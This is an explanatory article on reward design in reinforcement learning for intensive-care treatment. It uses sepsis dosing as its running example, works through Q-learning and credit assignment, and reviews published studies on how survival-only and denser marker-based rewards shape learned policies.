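# Intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning for medical treatment: what they add, what clinical knowledge they need, and how they affect safety

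## What does the reward do when a treatment policy is learned from hospital records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. Intensive care fits this description well because a clinician sets a dose, watches how the patient responds, and sets the next one. Each decision receives a numerical reward, and the program searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy here is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment decision. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy to a clinical protocol that can take in more detail about the individual patient.

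Researchers have to choose what to reward. Survival is the obvious choice, but it is known only after many treatment decisions, so they often add intermediate rewards for signs of progress.

### One patient as data

An invented patient, a 60-year-old woman weighing 70 kg, has sepsis caused by pneumonia. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's organs. Her mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is 56 mm Hg. Her blood lactate is 4.2 mmol/L, about twice the usual upper limit. Lactate rises when cells run short of oxygen, for example when low blood pressure cuts their supply. Her Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score is 9 out of 24, where higher is worse. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys). *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ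 Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updated the thresholds and the list of organ-support treatments, but earlier studies used the original score.

For a patient like her, the guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommend an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. They suggest at least 30 mL/kg of intravenous fluid in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for her. If her pressure stays low, they then suggest a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. After that the guidance is less specific, and either liberal or restrictive fluids may suit, depending on the patient and the hospital. Researchers hope past records can help guide these later decisions.

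To use her record, researchers first cut it into steps, usually four hours long. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) popularised this length, and 11 of the 13 earlier sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) averaged or summed the hospital's data within each step, which left 48 numbers, including age, weight, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate, creatinine, urine output and the SOFA score. These numbers are her *state*. The data run from up to 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after onset, so her stay yields at most 18 steps.

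The *action* is the treatment given in one four-hour step. Researchers sort the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each, which makes 25 combinations. Sun and Tang's fluid levels are zero, under 500 mL, 500 to 1,000 mL, 1,000 to 2,000 mL, and over 2,000 mL. Their vasopressor levels are zero and four ranges divided at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If her team gives 1,200 mL of fluid and runs norepinephrine at up to 0.10, the action is fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2, counting from zero. The action doesn't include antibiotics or any other treatment she receives.

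A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. Liu and colleagues liken these transition probabilities to a prognosis. The Markov assumption is that, given a patient's present state and treatment, her earlier history adds nothing to the forecast. It is doubtful that 48 numbers describe a patient well enough for this to hold, and small choices in summarising them can greatly change the learned policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from the clusters. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

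Grouping records into four-hour steps can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the patient's blood pressure drops at one o'clock and a nurse raises the norepinephrine dose at twenty past. A common way of preparing the data pairs each action with measurements from the previous window, so the drop appears to follow the dose increase that it prompted. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports this reversal in intensive-care patients on insulin, where it affected over 70% of the paired glucose readings and insulin changes that shared an interval. With this kind of reversal, an intermediate reward that includes a penalty for falling pressure would count against the drug that the clinician gave to correct it.

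Most of these records come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of research databases drawn from a Boston teaching hospital. MIMIC-III covers about 43,000 critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012, and 15 of the 21 studies in Liu and colleagues' review used it or its predecessor, MIMIC-II. Newer work has moved to MIMIC-IV. For example, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a steroid dosing policy from MIMIC-IV in 24-hour steps, then tested it on a separate database. Such tests matter because so much of the field's data reflects how one hospital treats its patients.

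### Return, action value and the Q-learning update

The quantity that learning tries to maximise is the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the record:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of +100 for survival that arrives 13 steps from now is worth about 88 today with γ = 0.99, but only about 51 with γ = 0.95. Gottesman and colleagues used γ = 0.95, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. Of their patients, 21% died, so the average final reward was 79 − 21 = 58, and discounting over a typical 13 steps reduced the value of the physicians' own policy to about 30.

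An *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following a particular policy afterwards. With reliable action values for the best possible policy, choosing a treatment is simple: compare the 25 numbers for the patient's present state and take the highest. Q-learning is a method of estimating those values from recorded steps. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give its basic update, which the program repeats for step after step of the data:

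Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

| Symbol | Meaning at the bedside |
|---|---|
| s | The patient's condition now, as 48 numbers |
| a | The fluid and vasopressor levels that her team chose |
| r | The reward for this step |
| s′ | Her condition four hours later |
| a′ | Any of the 25 combinations available at that point |
| max Q(s′, a′) | The estimated return from the best of those combinations |
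| γ | The discount on what comes later |
| α | The learning rate, a small fraction that limits how far one recorded step moves the estimate |

The term in square brackets is a correction, equal to a new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Suppose the old estimate for her treatment is 40, the best continuation from her next state has a value of 50, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. With no reward at this step, the correction is 49.5 − 40 = 9.5, and the estimate rises to 40.95. If the researchers have assigned a reward of +2 to a fall in lactate, and her lactate has fallen, the correction is 11.5 and the estimate rises to 41.15. An intermediate reward affects the policy through small differences like this one, accumulated over many thousands of recorded steps.

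No table could list every state described by 48 continuous measurements, so Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the Q values. The update follows the same logic as it would with a table.

### Learning without trying anything

In its simple tabular form, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge on the right values if every treatment is tried repeatedly in every state. In a hospital, that would mean giving patients doses that nobody has reason to think are safe, so researchers use *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns only from records of past decisions. Evaluation is mostly offline too. Of 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested their policies only on historical data, two used simulators, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

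The guarantee then no longer holds, and the "max" in the update becomes a source of error. The program takes the highest of 25 estimates, including estimates for treatments that clinicians almost never gave to such a patient. Those estimates rest on a handful of cases or on the network's extrapolation. Some will be too high by chance, the maximum tends to select those, and the update copies the error back into earlier states. A program learning online would discover the mistake by trying the overrated treatment, but one learning from hospital records cannot try it, so the mistake goes undetected.

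Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned with a reward for survival alone tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held no comparable group of untreated patients, so the program had no outcomes without treatment to compare with the poor outcomes after it. Raghu and colleagues also found that their policy differed from physicians' practice at SOFA scores above 15, where data were scarce, and they cautioned against relying on it there.

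Conservative offline methods are meant to limit the problem. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of treatments that the data do not support, while batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang used, rules out any treatment that clinicians were very unlikely to give in a given state. Neither method shows whether patients did badly because of a treatment or because they were sicker to begin with, so Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, does not treat conservatism as proof of clinical safety.

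*Off-policy evaluation* uses past records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Its best-known form, importance sampling, averages patients' returns, giving more weight to patients whose clinicians chose what the new policy would have chosen. Long runs of matching decisions are rare, so the estimate can depend on few patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report a sepsis policy for which 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen. The estimate is also in units of whatever reward the researchers chose, so a high score means more survivors only if the reward measures survival.

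### The reward as guide and as goal

A *terminal reward* comes once, at the end of the record, usually for survival or death. Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, while Sun and Tang gave +100 for survival and nothing otherwise. An *intermediate reward* comes during treatment and depends on signs of progress, such as the changes in SOFA and lactate that Raghu and colleagues added to their terminal reward. A reward is *sparse* or *dense* depending on how often it carries information. A terminal reward on its own is sparse because every earlier step earns zero, whereas a reward that responds to each four-hourly lactate value is dense. Intermediate rewards are usually dense, but a penalty for a rare event such as a major bleed is sparse.

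*Reward shaping* is the practice of adding intermediate rewards to a base reward to make learning easier. The learning update uses a single reward value, r, so it treats +2 for a lower lactate, intended as a hint, the same way as +100 for survival, the real aim. Both count toward the return, and the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return. The added reward can therefore change which policy is best, unless it takes a special mathematical form.

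Suppose the only reward is for bringing the patient's mean arterial pressure to 65 mm Hg. Norepinephrine, a vasopressor, will do that within the hour. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that a policy with this reward may give excessive vasopressor doses and cause long-term harm. More data would not fix this, and would probably make the policy better at the wrong task. Blood pressure is a *surrogate marker* here, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, so the policy can improve that outcome only to the extent that the two are linked.

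Combining several rewards does not remove the difficulty, because each needs a weight. Zhao points out that such weights embed judgments about timing, severity and trade-offs. If the rewards include SOFA and death, for example, the weights determine how many SOFA points count as much as one death, even when a researcher chooses them to make training run smoothly.

### Three dosing problems

Sepsis is the most familiar test case, and seven of the 21 studies in Liu and colleagues' review addressed it. As in the running example, the decisions concern fluids and vasopressors every few hours. The final outcome, survival to discharge or to 90 days, is clear but comes long after any single dose. The treatments also have delayed effects: excess fluid can collect in the tissues and impair organs after the blood pressure has improved.

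Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, and the safe range between too little and too much is narrow. Clinicians adjust the dose using the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), a blood test that measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot after the laboratory triggers clotting. More heparin lengthens this time. Because the aPTT responds directly to the drug, it is a natural intermediate reward, although a patient can still bleed or clot when it is in range.

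Good sedation is harder to define. Many patients on a ventilator need a sedative such as propofol, and often an opioid such as morphine for pain. Too little sedation leaves them distressed, while too much can lower blood pressure, suppress breathing and delay the day they come off the ventilator. Some studies judge depth of sedation by the bispectral index, a number computed from brain waves, but Liu and colleagues note that it has been validated more in operating theatres than in intensive care, where staff usually score the patient's behaviour instead. Survival alone would be a poor reward here, even if it were known immediately, because a patient can survive after days of avoidable pain. Comfort is part of the outcome, so the reward has to include it and weigh it against blood pressure and breathing at every step.

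## Why is survival alone hard to learn from?

Suppose the 60-year-old woman with pneumonia leaves hospital alive. Her record contains 18 treatment decisions and one good result, and a program rewarded only for survival has to work out which of the 18 helped. Determining which earlier decisions contributed to a later outcome is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Peng, Ding and colleagues gave it as their reason for adding an intermediate reward in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

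### How a final reward reaches an early decision

Q-learning updates the estimated value of each decision using only information from one step ahead, so a reward at the end of the record can affect the estimate for an early decision only by passing back through every decision in between.

Suppose survival earns a reward of +100, every estimate starts at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The program reads a patient's 18-step record from first step to last. For the first 17 steps, the reward and the best estimate in the next state are both zero, so no estimate changes. At step 18 the patient survives, and the estimate for that last treatment rises from 0 to 10. On the second reading, the best estimate in the state after step 17 is 10, so the estimate for the treatment at step 17 rises from 0 to 0.99.

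| Readings of the record | Step 1 | Step 16 | Step 17 | Step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.9 | 26 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

After 100 readings, the last treatment has its full value, while the first is still below 1 and will eventually reach 84. Reading the record backwards would speed this up, and rereading takes only computer time. But real records also involve chance, and Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct a biased estimate can grow exponentially with the delay.

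A penalty for death may not affect the estimates for earlier decisions at all. If the patient dies, the estimate for her last treatment falls to −10. But the update for step 17 uses the highest of the 25 estimates in the next state, and the 24 treatments she did not receive there still have estimates of zero, so the maximum is zero and the penalty does not reach the earlier steps. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this when they estimated the value of clinicians' decisions for the AI Clinician, because their update used the estimate for the treatment the patient actually received next instead of the maximum. They processed 500,000 patient records, drawn repeatedly from a training set of 13,666, before the estimates settled.

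Errors in the value estimates pass backward from one decision to the previous one, just as the reward does. Suppose the 25 treatments in some state are equally good, and each estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 25 will be about 10 points too high, and the update adds that excess to the estimates for the previous decision. Those estimates also have their own errors, so the highest of them will be nearly 20 points too high. When the only reward comes at the end, no measurement along the way corrects this growing error. To limit it, Raghu and colleagues used two networks, one to pick the best treatment and the other to supply its value.

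Instead of passing the final result back through the chain, a program could credit all 18 decisions with it directly, which is known as a Monte Carlo estimate. But every treatment in a survivor's record then gets a good mark, including the useless and harmful ones. These misleading marks cancel out only over a great many patients, so the estimates have high variance, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that delay increases it further.

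Discounting also shrinks the final reward as it is passed back to earlier decisions. Over the 17 steps from the last decision to the first, a reward of +100 becomes 84 with γ = 0.99, 42 with γ = 0.95 and 17 with γ = 0.9. If all stays were the same length, this would shrink the useful signal and the chance variation between patients equally. But stays differ in length, so discounting also favors earlier discharge. With γ = 0.95 and no penalty for death, a policy that discharged 55% of patients alive after five steps would score higher than one that discharged every patient alive after 18 steps.

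### Delay, noise and the number of sequences

Survival is hard to learn from for three separate reasons, and researchers often fail to distinguish them. Pignatelli and colleagues complain in particular that researchers confuse delayed rewards with sparse ones.

Delay between a decision and its result makes it harder to tell which decision caused the result. If too much fluid on the first morning damages a patient's lungs two days later, the program has to trace the damage back past a dozen later decisions. Many methods give more credit to recent actions, so they tend to attribute a death to whatever treatment came just before it. But delay alone may matter less than expected. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) used a survival-only reward with one-hour steps, or about 48 decisions per admission. Sun and Tang, who also rewarded only survival, compared steps of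 one, two, four and eight hours. Results varied with the learning set-up, but one-hour and two-hour steps produced the best and most stable policies, even though shorter steps put more decisions between an action and the final reward.

Survival is a noisy measure of a treatment decision because it also depends on things the decision doesn't control. Robust patients can survive poor care, and very sick patients can die despite good care. Suppose a treatment lowers mortality from 13% to 12% and harms nobody. Of 100 patients who receive it, 87 would have lived anyway, 12 die regardless, and one survives because of it, but we can't tell from the records which survivor that is.

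Data from more patients would average out the noise but would not remove confounding, the systematic error that arises because clinicians treat sicker patients more aggressively. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that this biased their learned policies against aggressive treatment. If clinicians in a larger database made treatment decisions the same way, the estimates would be more precise but just as biased.

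Survival alone is also hard to learn from because there are so many possible treatment sequences. With 25 options at each of 18 steps, there are about 10²⁵. Even three steps allow 15,625 sequences, roughly one for every patient in a typical sepsis cohort. Many different sequences end in survival, and *SpikeCredit* (2026) points out that many step-by-step explanations fit the same final result.

The Markov assumption makes the problem manageable because the program can value each treatment in each state without considering what came before. The AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 treatments, so it had to learn 18,750 values from roughly 200,000 recorded steps. That is about ten steps per value on average, but the steps are spread very unevenly. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and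 colleagues (2019) offered as reassurance that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less, which is about 13 recorded steps or fewer in a state of average size.

### How many patients would it take?

A clinical trial gives a sense of scale. Suppose researchers could randomise a single decision, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting its effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients needed in each arm is approximately

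n ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. For a fall in mortality from 13% to 12%, the difference is 0.01. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at that level is about 0.33, so d is 0.03 and n is about 17,000 per arm, or 34,000 patients in total.

Raghu and colleagues used a cohort of 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 (12.9%) died. Even if all the patients had been in the same condition and faced the same single decision, with one of two options chosen at random, the cohort would have been about half the size needed. In practice, the data had to cover 25 treatments, many kinds of patient and up to 18 decisions per patient.

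The comparison is not exact, because a reinforcement learning program doesn't have to prove each difference at the 5% level and can pool information from similar states. But it still has to rank the treatments, and a ranking based on differences this small will often be wrong. Nanayakkara (2022) similarly notes that terminal rewards in general make sense as a clinical objective but need many samples, while medical researchers have a fixed set of records.

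### What a faster marker changes

Suppose the treatment also lowers blood lactate within four hours, by 0.3 mmol/L on average, and that changes in lactate have a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L between patients. These figures are invented but plausible. The same formula gives d = 0.2 and n ≈ 390 per arm, about a fortieth of the number needed for mortality. Less chance variation builds up in four hours than in three days, and a measurement on a scale carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome. The reward also arrives in the same step as the treatment, so it enters the estimate in a single update.

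A marker such as lactate splits the question of whether a treatment improves survival into two easier ones. A few hundred patients can show whether the treatment lowers lactate. Every patient's record, whatever their treatment, provides some evidence on whether lower lactate leads to survival, and clinicians also have knowledge about this from outside the database. An intermediate reward takes the answer to the second question as given, which lets clinical knowledge make up for having too few patients.

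Rewarding a marker reduces the data needed only if the marker lies on the path from treatment to outcome, meaning that the treatment changes the marker and that change affects survival. If lactate only accompanies recovery without contributing to it, the program will be rewarded for giving a drug that lowers lactate by some other route without saving anyone. Even a marker on the path can mislead, since a vasopressor can correct a dangerously low blood pressure and still do harm that the pressure reading doesn't show. When the marker isn't on the path, the program needs only a little data to learn the wrong lesson.

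### The AI Clinician

The best-known system to learn from survival alone is the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died.

They counted how often each treatment was followed by each change of state, turned the counts into probabilities, and used these to compute the best policy by a method called policy iteration. The method repeats its calculation until the final reward has spread to every state, so it didn't matter that the reward spreads slowly. Sparse data was still a problem, and they discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In the 2019 reply, they reported that patients simulated with the model died at almost exactly the same rate as real patients, 22.47% against 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces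 the average result of the clinicians' treatment, which is a much easier test than predicting the result of a different treatment.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 500 different groupings of the patients, kept the policy that looked most reliable, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second database. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy gave less fluid than the clinicians did and used vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 implies a mortality of at most 8%, while 16.4% of those patients actually died in hospital. The estimate is probably too high, because halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two treatments would be astonishing in a field where, as Komorowski and colleagues noted, attempts at new treatments had uniformly failed for a decade or more.

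### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas turned a similar model into a simulator for comparing learning algorithms. It has 716 patient states and 25 treatments, with probabilities estimated from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. The reward is +1 for survival and zero otherwise. They set γ to 1 so that speed would not affect the return, which makes the expected return equal to the probability of survival.

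Choosing treatments at random gives 78% survival in the simulator, the same as the clinicians' policy, and the best possible policy gives 88%. Random choice does so well partly because the simulator excludes treatments that clinicians rarely gave. The ten-point gap between random choice and the best policy is spread over about ten decisions, so it averages roughly one percentage point per decision, the size of effect in the trial example above.

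Choudhary and colleagues ran five standard algorithms until their results stopped changing:

| Algorithm | Simulated patients needed | Survival reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 105,000 | 79% |
| Deep Q-Network | 242,000 | 86% |
| Q-learning | 286,000 | 84% |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 324,000 | 83% |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 387,000 | 86% |

Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, converged first but barely improved on random choice. Q-learning needed about 17 times as many patients as there were in the database used to build the simulator. Learning was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because the algorithms could try any treatment, the Markov assumption held exactly, and there was no hidden confounding. The patient counts exclude the runs used to tune each algorithm. The researchers did not test a denser reward for comparison, so the results show that the task is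 hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from the sparse reward.

### The case for rewarding survival alone

Despite all this, many researchers have chosen a survival-only reward. It is simple because it doesn't require weighting one marker against another. That is an advantage if, as *medR* (2026) reports, small changes in such weights can profoundly alter the learned policy. It is also hard to misspecify, since a policy cannot score well by improving a number that patients don't care about.

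Critics had suggested rewarding the avoidance of low blood pressure. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues argued that nobody knows the best pressure for a given patient, that randomised trials of different targets had found no difference in mortality, and that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can lead to worse survival. They wrote that junior doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and that senior colleagues have to remind them that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

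A survival reward can also be used across different conditions, whereas a reward based on lactate is of little use for a patient with a head injury. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, therefore calls a reward at the end of treatment the more reasonable choice. It adds that ignoring short-term signals altogether can stop a program from learning important links between states and treatments.

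Researchers still have to decide what counts as survival. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues trained the program on 90-day mortality but had to test it on hospital deaths, because the second database did not record later deaths. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) used death within 48 hours, which shortens the delay but ignores later deaths. Riachi and colleagues add that a yes-or-no reward leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay. For some patients, survival is no longer the aim. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because decisions made for a dying patient's comfort would have taught the program to stop vasopressors in the very sick.

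## How have sepsis rewards been made denser, and did it help?

Most denser sepsis rewards are based on changes in measurements that hospitals already record. The best-known example is the reward that Raghu and colleagues built in 2017 from the SOFA score and blood lactate. Later papers don't always print its formula the same way, so the original appears in full below.

### The SOFA and lactate reward

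For every four-hour step except the last, the reward is

r = −0.025 × [SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

As before, a prime marks the next step. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so a patient whose organ failure neither improves nor worsens loses 0.025. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at −1 and +1, so lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. At the last step the reward is +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not.

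The 60-year-old woman with pneumonia starts with a SOFA score of 9 and a lactate of 4.2 mmol/L. Depending on what happens in the next four hours, her treatment earns:

| Change over one step | Reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA falls from 9 to 7, lactate unchanged | +0.25 |
| SOFA stays at 9, lactate falls from 4.2 to 3.2 | +1.50 |
| SOFA rises from 9 to 11, lactate falls from 4.2 to 3.2 | +1.27 |
| SOFA falls from 9 to 0, lactate unchanged | +1.13 |
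| Nothing changes | −0.025 |

The reward for a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate is six times the reward for a two-point fall in SOFA, and larger than the reward for the complete recovery of every failing organ. A lactate fall of only 0.13 mmol/L, which could easily be measurement error, gets the same reward as a two-point fall in SOFA.

Raghu and colleagues chose the weights so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the terminal one. They added the tanh because the largest changes in lactate were much bigger than the average change. These reasons explain why they limited the size of the intermediate rewards, but not why lactate should count for so much more than organ failure. They tried several sets of weights but did not report how the ones they rejected performed.

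In the terminal reward, survival and death are 30 points apart. A SOFA point is worth 0.125, so one death counts as much as 240 SOFA points, ten times the length of the scale. Lactate has much more influence than SOFA. Before discounting, a treatment that lowers lactate by 0.15 mmol/L without saving anyone gains 0.3 points on average, the same as a treatment that saves one extra patient in 100.

Because of the tanh, a gradual fall in lactate can bring more reward than an equal fall in one step. If SOFA stays the same, a fall of 3 mmol/L in one step gives a reward of about 2.0. A fall of 1 mmol/L in each of three steps gives a total of about 4.5, although the patient spends eight more hours with a raised lactate. The formula also does not have the form that would guarantee an unchanged best policy.

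Raghu and colleagues describe their 2017 reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but the formula does so only weakly. A patient stuck at a score of 20 loses 0.025 per step, the same as a patient stuck at 2. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different first term, the tanh of the number of organ systems that score above zero, which penalises every step with any organ failure, even when the patient is improving. With a weight of −0.025 the difference is tiny, between 0.019 and 0.025 points per step, but anyone who copies the later formula is not using the 2017 reward.

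The reward's density depends on how often staff measure lactate. Many hospitals don't test it every four hours, and researchers commonly fill the gaps by carrying the last result forward, as Tan and colleagues did. The recorded lactate then stays flat until the next blood test, when the whole change appears. If a patient's lactate fell over twelve hours between tests, the credit goes to the treatment she received in the last four. *medR* warns that rewards computed from filled-in values can mislead for this reason.

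The 2017 study can't show whether the added rewards helped, because it included no policy rewarded only for survival for comparison. Among patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when clinicians happened to give the doses the policy recommended, but this pattern did not hold for scores above 15. Raghu and colleagues also estimated that the policy would outperform clinicians, but cautioned that the estimate might be unreliable. Their policy always picks a single treatment, so whenever a clinician had picked another, the estimate relied on a model's prediction instead of the patient's actual result.

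### Blood pressure and early-warning scores

Some rewards depend on whether a measurement is within a target range, rather than on how it changes. *medR* gives the example of +1 whenever mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mm Hg, and warns that this reward would encourage any treatment that directly raises blood pressure. Still, a target range is easy to explain to clinicians, and intensive-care staff measure blood pressure constantly, unlike lactate.

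The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospital staff use to spot patients who are getting worse, covers more of the patient's condition. It adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, need for extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, for a total between 0 and 20. Tan and colleagues tested a version in which the reward is minus the next step's score divided by 20, so a score of 10 gives a reward of −0.5. At the last step, the reward is −1 if the patient dies in hospital and 0 if the patient survives.

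This reward has a serious flaw because it can favor early death over survival. Suppose one patient has a steady score of 5 for 17 steps and survives, losing 0.25 at each step for a total of −4.25. Another has a score of 12 for three steps and then dies, for a total of −2.8. The second patient's return is higher, even with discounting at 0.99 per step. To avoid this, a reward that subtracts points for continued illness needs a far larger penalty for death.

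### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied a dense reward to the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and clinicians can then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. The researchers trained their model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The model made one yes-or-no decision an hour, for up to 120 hours.

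The reward was a weighted combination of death in hospital, changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) appraise the study for clinicians in *ABC'S of AI* and give two of the weights, −20 for death and +1 for a decrease in norepinephrine. They warn that small hourly rewards could add up to outweigh the penalty for death.

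Discounting makes this more likely. The discount factor was 0.99 per one-hour step, so a death 100 hours ahead counts as about −7.3 at the time of the decision. Eight early reductions in norepinephrine would outweigh it.

The norepinephrine reward is also awkward for this particular decision. Vasopressin raises blood pressure itself, so clinicians can turn the norepinephrine down once they start it, and Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two trials that found this effect. Starting vasopressin will thus tend to earn the reward whether or not the patient is better off. The learned rule did recommend the drug for far more patients than clinicians gave it to:

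| In the external hospitals | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at that point (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The reward may have caused some of this, but nobody has tested that directly. Starting at a dose of 0.20 is not unusual in itself. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines recommend adding vasopressin at about 0.25 to 0.50, and one trial started it at a median of 0.16.

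When clinicians' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were about half as high, while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. But the mortality result lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all parts of the reward equal weight, used two-hour steps, or set the discount factor to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.79 to 1.11).

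Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and they would have liked the opposite test, with a death penalty too large for the other rewards to outweigh. They also consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, though, and better timing could matter more.

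An unmeasured difference between patients could also explain the result. It would need to change both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by a factor of about 1.46. Murray and colleagues note that the data lacked some obvious candidates, such as whether the patient received the right antibiotics.

A trial is now testing the timing of vasopressin, though not the learned rule itself. The trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, compares two starting points in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho: when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and when they reach 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the earlier start saves lives, the rule will look more plausible, but that won't show that the dense reward was responsible for the rule, because Kalimouttou and colleagues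 did not train a survival-only version.

### What happens when only the reward changes?

Testing whether denser rewards help requires training policies on the same patients with different rewards. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and one-hour steps. They took their dense reward from Peng and colleagues, who used a model to predict the patient's risk of dying within 30 days. The reward at each step is the fall in the log-odds of death. If the estimated risk drops from 20% to 10%, for example, the reward is 0.81.

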